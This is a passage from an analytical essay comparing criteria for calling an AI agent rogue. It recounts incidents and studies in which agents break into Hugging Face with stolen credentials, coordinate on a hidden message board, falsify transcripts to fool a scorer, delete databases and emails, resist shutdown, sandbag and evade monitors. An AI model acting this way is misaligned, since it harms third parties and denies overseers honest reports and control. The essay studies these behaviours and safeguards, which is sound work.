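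A more capable agent might give no such warning. In the earlier calculation, the agent with a one-in-ten chance of success complied because the expected loss from resisting outweighed the expected gain. With a nine-in-ten chance, the same agent would gain 7 by resisting. A developer who tested it only in a secure laboratory would see it obey every time but learn little about what it would do elsewhere. A model may also comply because it recognises that it is being tested, a possibility that Palisade raises about aligned behaviour in general.

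An agent can resist shutdown only when someone tries to stop it, or when it expects them to. Until then, an agent that would resist may look exactly like one that wouldn't. If the criterion applies only to agents that have already resisted, it can't help prevent the first incident. If it applies to agents that would resist, people have to rely on staged tests, and the maths experiments show that the results can depend heavily on a single sentence.

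The criterion also misses agents that do harm but stop as soon as they are told to. PocketOS's coding agent erased the live database without resisting anyone. Yue's agent did less damage, but she lost the same emails she would have lost if it had ignored her on purpose.

The best argument for this criterion is that resisting shutdown makes every other kind of mistake harder to correct. If an agent has misunderstood its task, someone who notices can limit the damage by stopping it, but only if the agent lets them. Resistance also makes the agent harder to recall. Once an investigator has ruled out a lost shutdown order, conflicting instructions and a technical fault, even one clear case of resistance is a good reason to take an agent out of service, whatever its task was.

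Deployers can reduce the problem by using a stop mechanism that doesn't depend on the agent. A stop order sent as a chat message may have to pass through the agent's own software and perhaps its model, as Yue's did. A switch on the host machine works even if the agent never reads the message, provided the agent has no permission to change the switch or start a copy elsewhere. If the agent can delete email in bulk, its owner should also be able to use the switch from a phone.

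## Is an agent rogue when its goals diverge from its deployers'?

Suppose an IT firm tells a dental practice's reminder agent to keep the calendar full, and the agent books appointments for patients who don't exist. The practice admits to owning the agent, the receptionist reads its activity reports, the IT firm can recall it, and the agent stops as soon as anyone tells it to. It isn't rogue by any of the four criteria discussed so far, but it is rogue by the goal criterion because it is pursuing an outcome its deployer did not intend and would reject.

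### What it means for an agent to have a goal

An agent has a goal, in the sense relevant here, if it adjusts its actions as circumstances change, in ways that keep leading towards the same result. It doesn't have to be conscious. A program that emails every patient at nine each morning doesn't have the goal of filling the clinic's calendar, since it sends the same emails whether or not anyone books. If an agent phones the patients who ignored its emails and offers evening slots to those who can't come in the morning, a full calendar is a reasonable guess at its goal. To guess this is to predict that the agent will try another way of filling the calendar if someone blocks the one it is using.

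The same behaviour can fit several goals. While real patients are waiting, an agent that aims to get people treated behaves much like one that aims only to fill the calendar. Their behaviour differs once the waiting list is empty. To identify an agent's goal, people therefore look for situations where the possible goals would lead to different actions. They also read the reasoning many models write out before acting, although Anthropic learned from its test intrusions not to take such reasoning at face value.

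An agent may try to get a password to open an account, and open the account to finish its task. Alan Woodward considered only the final task when he denied that OpenAI's agent had gone rogue. The criterion as worded also includes the intermediate steps, because an agent that plans and carries out a break-in is pursuing the break-in as an outcome, whatever its final goal.

### Whose goals count

Suppose the laboratory that developed the reminder agent's model trained it not to mislead people, but the IT firm instructs it to tell every patient that only one slot is left. A patient asks whether that is true. Whatever the agent answers, it will go against what either the laboratory or the firm wants.

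Under this criterion, the deployer's goals take precedence in such conflicts because the deployer gave the agent its task. The agent can still openly refuse to lie without being rogue, since it is declining a task rather than pursuing a different outcome. If it pretends to comply and secretly tells patients the truth, it is rogue under this criterion, even though many people would approve.

Judging the agent by its deployer's goals can leave the owner unprotected. If the IT firm set up the agent to steer patients towards a rival practice that was paying the firm, the agent would be serving its deployer's goals while harming its owner.

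### Four kinds of divergence

An agent's goals can diverge from its deployer's in at least four ways:

- The agent has a lasting aim of its own. Whether it is sending reminders or doing the accounts, it tries to acquire more computing power.
- It pursues the intended task by forbidden means. To fill an empty slot, it breaks into another practice's patient list.
- Its deployer specified the task badly. The IT firm asked for a full calendar when it wanted patients treated, and the agent invented patients.
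- An outsider has hijacked it. A patient's email contains a concealed instruction to send him everyone's records, and the agent follows it.

The remedies differ from case to case. Rewording the task should stop the agent from inventing patients, and keeping the malicious email away from it should prevent the hijacking. An agent that breaks into patient lists to fill slots has no reason to do so when there are no slots to fill, but an agent with a lasting aim will still pursue it in its next job.

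When nobody has stated a rule, it is hard to tell whether an agent used forbidden means or was given a bad specification. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 88 per cent of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. Nobody had told it not to, but anyone who knows what chess is would understand that this isn't winning. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

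### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI developed, deployed and owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so its goals are clearly the ones to compare with theirs. The incident is also unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report in August, as did three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI from the transcripts of about 1,300 agents. They were not paid, but OpenAI helped set the scope of their questions and could redact confidential information.

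OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a particular weakness. The agent had to use that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text, called a flag, under instructions that any other method would fail. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

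Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

There had been warnings since May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to unusual activity, which they traced to agents using the store as a message board during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July heavy use by agents took the store down, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company fixed that problem, erased the messages and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not recognised the significance of the message board.

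Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found another way to leave messages in the store and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended weakness. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they believed that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting their flags. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the scorer they expected. They tried to substitute easier programs for the ones they had to attack, falsify the records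 of their actions, and find out how the scorer worked.

Some agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face, which hosts data about AI tests. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that users had exposed online, and it shared them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files. Others stopped what they were doing to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. They gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

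Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system could assign an agent several motives, and it classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting task solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack.

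OpenAI says the agents cheated by looking for solutions online. The investigators' classification suggests that about 60 per cent of these agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, goes further, calling the attack an elaborate cover-up. On either account, cheating or cover-up, the agents wanted to pass an automated test.

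In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI shut down the ExploitGym tests, disclosed its role the next day, and on 25 July stopped all training and use of the research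 model.

### Did the agents only obey?

Some commentators deny that the agents departed from their task. Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, argues that a so-called rogue agent does what people told it or allowed it to do. He compares it to a GPS told to reach the airport as fast as possible, which might send the car through a park if it had no other constraints. Trent thinks OpenAI's agents did something similar, because they inferred that Hugging Face had information that would help them score well. Ward sees the same pattern in the summer's incidents and the chess experiment, where the models pursued the objective they were given.

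An online essay about the incident, *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, takes the opposite view and calls the attack one of the most egregious known examples of reward hacking.

The GPS analogy leaves out two differences. OpenAI told the agents which weakness to use and ruled out other methods, whereas nobody had told the GPS to stay out of parks. A GPS also can't recognise that driving through a park is wrong, but many of the agents wrote that they were going beyond what anyone had authorised. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

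Wijk and colleagues searched between 10 and 30 transcripts for this kind of awareness, so they can't say exactly how common it was. They often found agents recognising that their own or other agents' behaviour was unintended, and found none concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. *CS2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. Agents given an impossible sorting task often cheated even if the instructions prohibited it, and often admitted that they were being dishonest.

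A few of OpenAI's agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. The agent that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed the email because it would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get access. Ethical limits evidently could change what these agents did but rarely stopped them from taking part. In all the transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

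Coordinators persuaded some agents to give up their own chances of success by ending their runs early or disabling the programs they were supposed to attack. The aim was to learn something about the scorer that might help others. An agent that cared only about its assigned task would have had little reason to agree, though many of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One that still had a very large budget hesitated before deciding that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational.

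OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to the message board. Agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. If so, they were obeying one another rather than OpenAI, which resembles a hijacking with no outsider involved.

Later experiments support the idea that agents influence one another in this way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested more than 20,000 agents running on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When agents saw in the shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70 per cent of agents that had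 earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. A deployer that tests agents one at a time could therefore greatly underestimate how often they will cheat in a group.

The obedience argument is stronger when applied to training, because OpenAI discovered that it had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. In that sense, the agents were doing what OpenAI had taught them. This helps explain where their goals came from, but the goals still differed from OpenAI's.

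Trent is right that the evidence doesn't point to malice or rebellion, and it doesn't clearly point to a lasting aim either. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating stopped pursuing Hugging Face when it found no connection to the programs it was trying to replace, which suggests that the attack was only a means of passing the test. However, the investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

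The evidence best supports classifying the incident as an intended task pursued by forbidden means, with impossible tasks and encouragement from other agents making it worse. Even if only the final goal counts, as Woodward's view implies, the agents fail the test. They were pursuing a passing score, while OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do and would have rejected a score obtained by deceiving the scorer, since it would have been a false measurement.

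The setting also mattered. In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it ran them with the software and standing instructions from its public products. Trent's practical advice, which includes narrow permissions, strong isolation and human approval for serious actions, therefore doesn't depend on his claim that the agents were obedient.

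### If every divergence counts

Most incidents are far less serious. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published figures for 20 models on how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the test has 25 scenarios, and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using.

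The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with those in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
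| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Suppose that one instance of cheating makes an agent rogue, and that an agent cheats independently on each task at these rates. Within 100 tasks, an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 55 per cent chance of becoming rogue, and one running on Claude Fable 5.2 would have a chance of more than 98 per cent. An agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash would almost certainly be rogue after five tasks. Rates in everyday use may be lower if the scenarios offer more opportunities to cheat than most real tasks do. Even so, if any divergence counts, most agents that do enough work will eventually become rogue.

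The rates also depend on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one set of programming tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than earlier OpenAI models, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table. The newer model may have improved, or Gray Swan's scenarios may not bring out the same behaviour.

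Most divergence does little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's database, which has the same title as the essay, *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. About 41 per cent are rated as causing no real damage and another 38 per cent as causing minor, recoverable losses. Only 121, or 3.4 per cent, involve severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model sorted them into categories. People are also more likely to complain about serious incidents than trivial ones, so the share of severe cases among all divergences is probably lower.

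Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that small cheats are a warning about how a model will behave when more is at stake. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. OpenAI's research model had also been cheating in training before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers therefore have good reason to investigate every cheat, but calling every agent that cheats rogue would put the agent that deleted a shared file in the same category as the 700 that attacked a company.

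### Hidden goals

Goal divergence is the only one of the five criteria that can identify an agent that hides its aims from an attentive owner. Suppose the reminder agent has acquired the aim of sending patients to another practice. It gives them slightly inconvenient times, and when they complain, it mentions that the other practice has openings. The receptionist reads every message and sees only polite service. The agent has an owner, a monitor and a working off switch, and it has never resisted being stopped.

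Agents whose goals diverge from their deployers' are hard to identify, and asking them about their goals is unlikely to help. According to CyberScoop, when users challenged models that had cheated in the British tests, fewer than half called the rule-breaking wrong. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its limits and tried to avoid detection or conceal its actions. The catalogue can't include agents that concealed their actions successfully.

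Outside judges make mistakes too. Efroni warns that both humans and AI systems can be unreliable at recognising reward hacking, and proposes planting opportunities to cheat in ways that software can detect automatically. This works well for measuring how often agents exploit the planted opportunities, but an agent that recognises the test may choose not to cheat.

Suppose that one agent in 100 has a hidden goal, and that a test never flags an agent without one. If the test detects 60 per cent of the agents with hidden goals, an agent that passes has about a 0.4 per cent chance of having one, down from 1 per cent before the test. If most agents with hidden goals recognise the test, and it detects only 5 per cent of them, the chance after passing is still about 0.95 per cent. Passing is then almost worthless as evidence, and the deployer may not know which of these detection rates is closer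 to that of its own test.

The Hugging Face incident is only partly a case of hidden goals. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of an agent's actions, all of them obvious, small-scale tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and seldom showed interest in deceiving humans. The investigators cautioned that they might have missed subtler deception, partly because they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to look for it.

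The agents' written reasoning was candid, and they showed no interest in falsifying it. One wondered whether anything was recording its thoughts. If they had expected the scorer to read their reasoning, they might have been more guarded, and investigators would have known much less about their motives. The agents also discussed their plans on a message board in OpenAI's own systems. Nobody was reading what they wrote, which was a bigger problem in this case than the risk of falsified reasoning.

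### Divergence and danger

The criterion covers several incidents that other criteria miss. The coding agent PocketOS deployed erased a live database, which the company certainly would have rejected. Summer Yue's email agent deleted messages she had told it to leave alone. The agent MJ Rathbun's attack on a software maintainer is less clear. Its operator denied ordering the attack but kept the agent running, so it is hard to say whether the operator rejected the outcome.

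Harm can also occur without divergent goals. An agent that emails private data to the wrong Mike is pursuing the right outcome but making a mistake. Knight Capital's trading program caused damage without pursuing any outcome in the sense used here.

A more serious gap is that the criterion misses agents that faithfully serve malicious deployers. An agent that runs a fraud exactly as the fraudster wishes has no diverging goals, and the better it understands the fraudster's intentions, the less rogue it is by this criterion. Replacing the deployer's goals with humanity's would cover this case, but someone would then have to decide what humanity wants.

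OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to deliberately use groups of agents for attacks like the one its own agents carried out on Hugging Face. If a criminal had ordered that attack, Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage, but none of the 700 agents would have been rogue by this criterion.

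## Which criterion best tracks danger?

Each of the five criteria misses some dangerous agents and flags some harmless ones. Comparing them requires a measure of danger that doesn't depend on any of them.

### Expected harm

Danger here means expected harm, which is the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. If a dental practice's reminder agent has a 1 per cent chance of erasing patient records that would cost £50,000 to reconstruct, its expected harm is £500. An agent that is certain to waste £500 of the dentists' time by double-booking them is equally dangerous on this measure. That comparison would be misleading if nobody could reconstruct the records, so irreversible harm, such as the leak of a confidential document, needs a separate note.

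The five criteria are more informative than a definition based on expected harm because people can, at least in principle, find out whether an agent meets them without first knowing how much harm it will do. Defining a rogue agent as one with high expected harm would track danger as well as any criterion could, but only because danger is part of the definition. Yoshua Bengio's definition, which depends on whether a system could cause a catastrophe, has much the same drawback. Similarly, an insurer who defined a bad driver as one likely to crash would still have to ask about age, mileage and past convictions before setting a price.

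### Seven incidents compared

The table applies the criteria to seven incidents involving AI agents. The count of 41 workers (programs that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems) comes from OpenAI.

| Incident | No known owner | Unmonitored | Beyond recall | Resisted shutdown | Goals diverged | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's coding agent | No | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Erased a live database and its backups |
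| Summer Yue's email agent | No | No | No | No evidence | Yes | Deleted hundreds of emails |
| MJ Rathbun | At first | Mostly | No | No | Unclear | Attacked one person's reputation |
| Anthropic's test intrusions | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, in their methods | Broke into at least three organisations' systems and reached private data |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Sent one false report, which ended up as spam |
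| Australian Medicare portal | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, in its methods | Took non-public data |
| Hugging Face | No | Partly | No | No evidence | Yes | Ran code on 41 workers and copied four private code repositories |

Goal divergence applies to six of the seven incidents and perhaps to the seventh, MJ Rathbun. A lack of monitoring clearly applies to three and partly to two more. The ownership criterion applies only to MJ Rathbun, and the recall and shutdown criteria apply to none. In at least three incidents, the agents obtained private data, and nobody can be sure of undoing that.

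The table contains only one near-harmless case, the police tip, which counts as a false positive for both the monitoring and goal criteria. We can't learn much more about false positives from the table, because it lists incidents, and an agent that does nothing wrong doesn't cause one. Larger samples provide better evidence. For example, nearly all of the test runs Anthropic reviewed would have been false positives for the monitoring criterion.

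The selection also favours goal divergence. An incident tends to make news as rogue AI when an agent does something its deployer didn't want, while newspapers are more likely to report a fraud that an agent runs as instructed simply as a fraud. Four of the seven incidents became public because OpenAI or Anthropic investigated its own agents and disclosed what it found, and companies that never search their records have nothing to disclose. Even if the seven were a random sample, finding none beyond recall would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share of up to about 35 per cent.

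The harm done is uncertain too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

Actual harm can also be a poor guide to danger. MJ Rathbun damaged one person's reputation, but Shambaugh worries that agents already in use could carry out blackmail threats. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last. Hugging Face's losses were limited, but agents with the same abilities and a different target might have done far more damage.

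### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula, made up for this comparison and filled with invented numbers, shows how the criteria relate to danger:

*H* = *p* × *r* × (*D* + *S*)

Here *p* is the chance that an agent is acting harmfully, and *r* is the harm it does each day if it is, which is always 10 units in the table. *D* is the number of days until somebody notices, and *S* is the number of days after that until somebody stops it. *H* is the expected harm.

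| Agent | *p* | *D* + *S* (days) | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals diverged, but watched and easy to stop | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Abandoned by its owner | 0.01 | 65 | 6.5 |
| Beyond recall | 0.01 | 3,650 | 365 |
| Goals diverged and beyond recall | 0.5 | 3,650 | 18,250 |
| Obedient tool of a malicious owner | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

The agent beyond recall is fifty times less likely to be acting harmfully than the watched agent, but its expected harm is 365 times as great because it runs for ten years instead of five hours. This ranking depends on the numbers chosen. If the agent beyond recall had about a 1 in 36,500 chance of being harmful, the two agents' expected harm would be equal. An agent that only posts weather forecasts from forgotten machines might well be that safe.

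The malicious owner's tool meets none of the five criteria. People know who owns it, and the owner watches it, can stop it at any time and gets exactly what they asked for. It is still more dangerous than any agent in the table that meets only one criterion. Defenders of the criteria can reply that "rogue" was never meant to cover every dangerous agent, and that the police already deal with people who misuse tools. This is reasonable, but a list of rogue agents would then leave out some of the most dangerous agents.

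Each criterion mainly affects one term of the formula. Goal divergence raises *p*, and a lack of monitoring lengthens *D*. Shutdown resistance and the inability to recall an agent lengthen *S*. A missing owner also lengthens *S*, because victims can't ask anyone to switch the agent off, and it may raise *p* if owners who expect to stay hidden take less care.

None of the five criteria measures *r*, which depends on what the agent can do and what it can reach. If *r* rises from 10 to 10,000, the expected harm from the watched agent rises from 1 to 1,000, but its status under every criterion stays the same. An agent that can only send text messages and one that can break into a hospital's network could be classified the same way under all five.

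The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, as it would if an agent cheated a few customers every day. PocketOS's agent did its damage in a single deletion. One way to allow for this is to add a one-off harm, *K*, that occurs as soon as the agent starts to act harmfully:

*H* = *p* × (*K* + *r* × (*D* + *S*))

With *K* = 1,000 and *r* back at 10, the watched agent has an expected harm of 501, and the agent that cannot be recalled has 375. The order reverses because stopping an agent quickly helps little if it has already done its worst damage.

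Real incidents rarely provide clear values for *D* and *S*. According to OpenAI, its agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July, which makes *D* about 11 days. OpenAI halted the tests about a day later. But people at OpenAI had noticed part of the problem in June, before the attack began. *S* could also be longer than a day. By 23 July, staff had reported that every running version of the research model's family was shut down, but OpenAI then found another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July.

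For Hugging Face, the attack lasted only about two days, because the company locked the agents out itself on 13 July. Harm to a victim can therefore end before the deployer notices anything.

A deployer can shorten *D* and *S* together. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. For any attempt the classifier recognises, this cuts *D* + *S* almost to zero and can also prevent a one-off harm.

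### Multiplying motive, capability and weakened control

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) also multiplies three quantities, but it uses test scores instead of probabilities and days. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure an AI model's misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and ability to evade monitoring. The framework borrows from theories in psychology and criminology that trace harmful conduct to motivation, ability and weak control acting together.

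Each score is an average of several aspects, and the researchers used 29 tests to measure 13 aspects in all. Motive includes self-preservation and power-seeking. Capability includes hacking and knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear harm. Evasion includes deceiving and sabotaging a monitor. In one test of self-preservation, the researchers found dilemmas that a model always answered the same way, changed them so that its usual answer would threaten its survival, and recorded how often it switched. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, they checked whether a model did worse on questions about hazardous knowledge when told it was being evaluated.

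They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the combined scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. To find out whether the scores predicted anything, they built 400 simulated cases from 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent short of memory on a shared computer could kill another agent's program and present this as routine housekeeping to the monitor, another AI model. An agent failed a case if it carried out the harmful action and the monitor didn't detect it.

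The combined scores are much better for ranking models overall than for predicting how a particular model will behave in a particular situation. The correlation between a model's combined score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. A straight line therefore accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation. For individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, and a straight line accounts for only about 32 per cent.

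Capability alone did not explain the differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.2, but it failed more often and was more inclined to evade its monitor. Most models could tell they were being monitored, but few acted on it. Scores averaged 0.71 for situational awareness and 0.21 for sabotage.

Huang and colleagues also tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, safer. Further training against its worst motives cut its failure rate from 32 to 25 per cent. Warning the monitor about the model's most common methods of evasion cut it only to 30 per cent, and doing both cut it to 22 per cent. In this test, changing the model's goals helped more than improving the monitoring.

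The correlation of 0.84 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on 13 models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Even if the 13 were an independent random sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Some correlation is also almost built in, because evading a monitor counts both towards a model's score and towards failing a case.

Some of the tests also define misaligned motives loosely. Curiosity is one of the five motives, and a model scores higher on it for asking a user to clarify an ambiguous question, which most users would welcome. In one scenario, the agent's standing instructions are to keep a hidden copy of some malware and leave this out of its report. An agent that does so is obeying its deployer, so it isn't rogue by the goal criterion.

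Huang and colleagues multiply the three scores because they think loss of control requires all three factors. A model with no harmful abilities is harmless whatever its motives, and multiplication correctly gives it a risk of zero. Taking the lowest of the three scores would also give zero. But suppose one model scores 0.5 on every factor, while another scores 0.9 for motive, 0.9 for capability and 0.15 for evasion. Multiplication gives 0.125 and about 0.12, so the two models look about equally risky. Using the lowest score, the first model is more than three times as risky as the second. The correlation supports multiplication in particular only if multiplication predicts failures better than the alternatives do.

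Multiplication makes sense in the formula for *H* because harm per day times a number of days gives an amount of harm. Test scores don't have units like these, so a model that scores 0.6 for hacking isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 0.3. Multiplying the scores is a sensible way to decide which models to examine first, but it doesn't show that a model with a combined score of 0.12 is twice as likely to escape control as one with 0.06.

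The framework includes capability, which all five criteria leave out. However, it tests models, not the arrangements around them, so a deployer can't use it to find out whether an agent has an owner or whether anyone could shut down every copy.

### Grading the evidence

A month earlier, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) had graded the evidence for properties like these separately rather than combining them into one estimate. They argue that each property is a necessary contributor in theories of loss of control, but that nobody knows whether all of them together would be sufficient, and that there is no validated model of how they combine.

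The researchers selected 19 studies covering eight properties. For each study, three of them independently judged whether it really measured the property, whether it covered all the important aspects, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. A study with a serious failing on any of these counted as speculative. Of the remaining studies, those that did well on at least two of the three counted as strong evidence.

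Most of their properties relate to one of the five criteria, though the match isn't exact. The table's last column is an interpretation and not part of their verdicts.

| Property | Verdict | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Goal divergence |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that suits training but not later use) | Weakly plausible | Goal divergence |
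| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Shutdown resistance |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Monitoring |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Monitoring |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Recall |
| Agency | Weakly plausible | Capability |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Capability |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, so a risk with that rating could still be large. In one of the two studies of reward hacking, models trained on tasks that were easy to cheat at went on to rewrite the program that calculated their rewards. They did so less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training didn't eliminate the behaviour. The two studies of self-preservation relied on artificial crises, so the models may have been playing a role or following cues in the scenario. Strategic deception had the broadest support, though mostly from experiments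 that strongly encouraged it.

No study rated well on whether its findings would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues point out that there may be no responsible way to meet this standard for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should release an agent onto the internet to see whether it can spread.

The grades are also somewhat subjective. All three raters agreed on 60 per cent of the 75 ratings, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the low value partly to the raters' heavy use of the middle grade, and a statistic better suited to such cases gave 0.67. The researchers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results.

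The studies cover models up to mid-2025, and later evidence has made some of the verdicts out of date. Replication was speculative because two studies disagreed, but in two later experiments, in 2026, models copied themselves from machine to machine without human help. Evidence of reward hacking no longer comes only from artificial experiments, since OpenAI's agents attacked a real company to pass a test.

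On situational awareness, the verdict of Uuk and colleagues ranged from highly implausible to weakly plausible, depending on how strictly they graded. This is hard to reconcile with the high scores in the November framework. Newer models may be better at recognising their situation, or the tests may measure different things. Uuk and colleagues were concerned that models might recognise published test questions from their training data, whereas one of the framework's tests asked models to find a monitoring program among a set of files.

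This evidence is too uneven to rank the five criteria. It is weakest on agents' ability to replicate and survive attempts to remove them, where the stakes seem highest based on the formula.

### How one condition leads to another

Scoring each property separately can hide the links between them. An agent that meets one criterion often becomes more likely to meet others.

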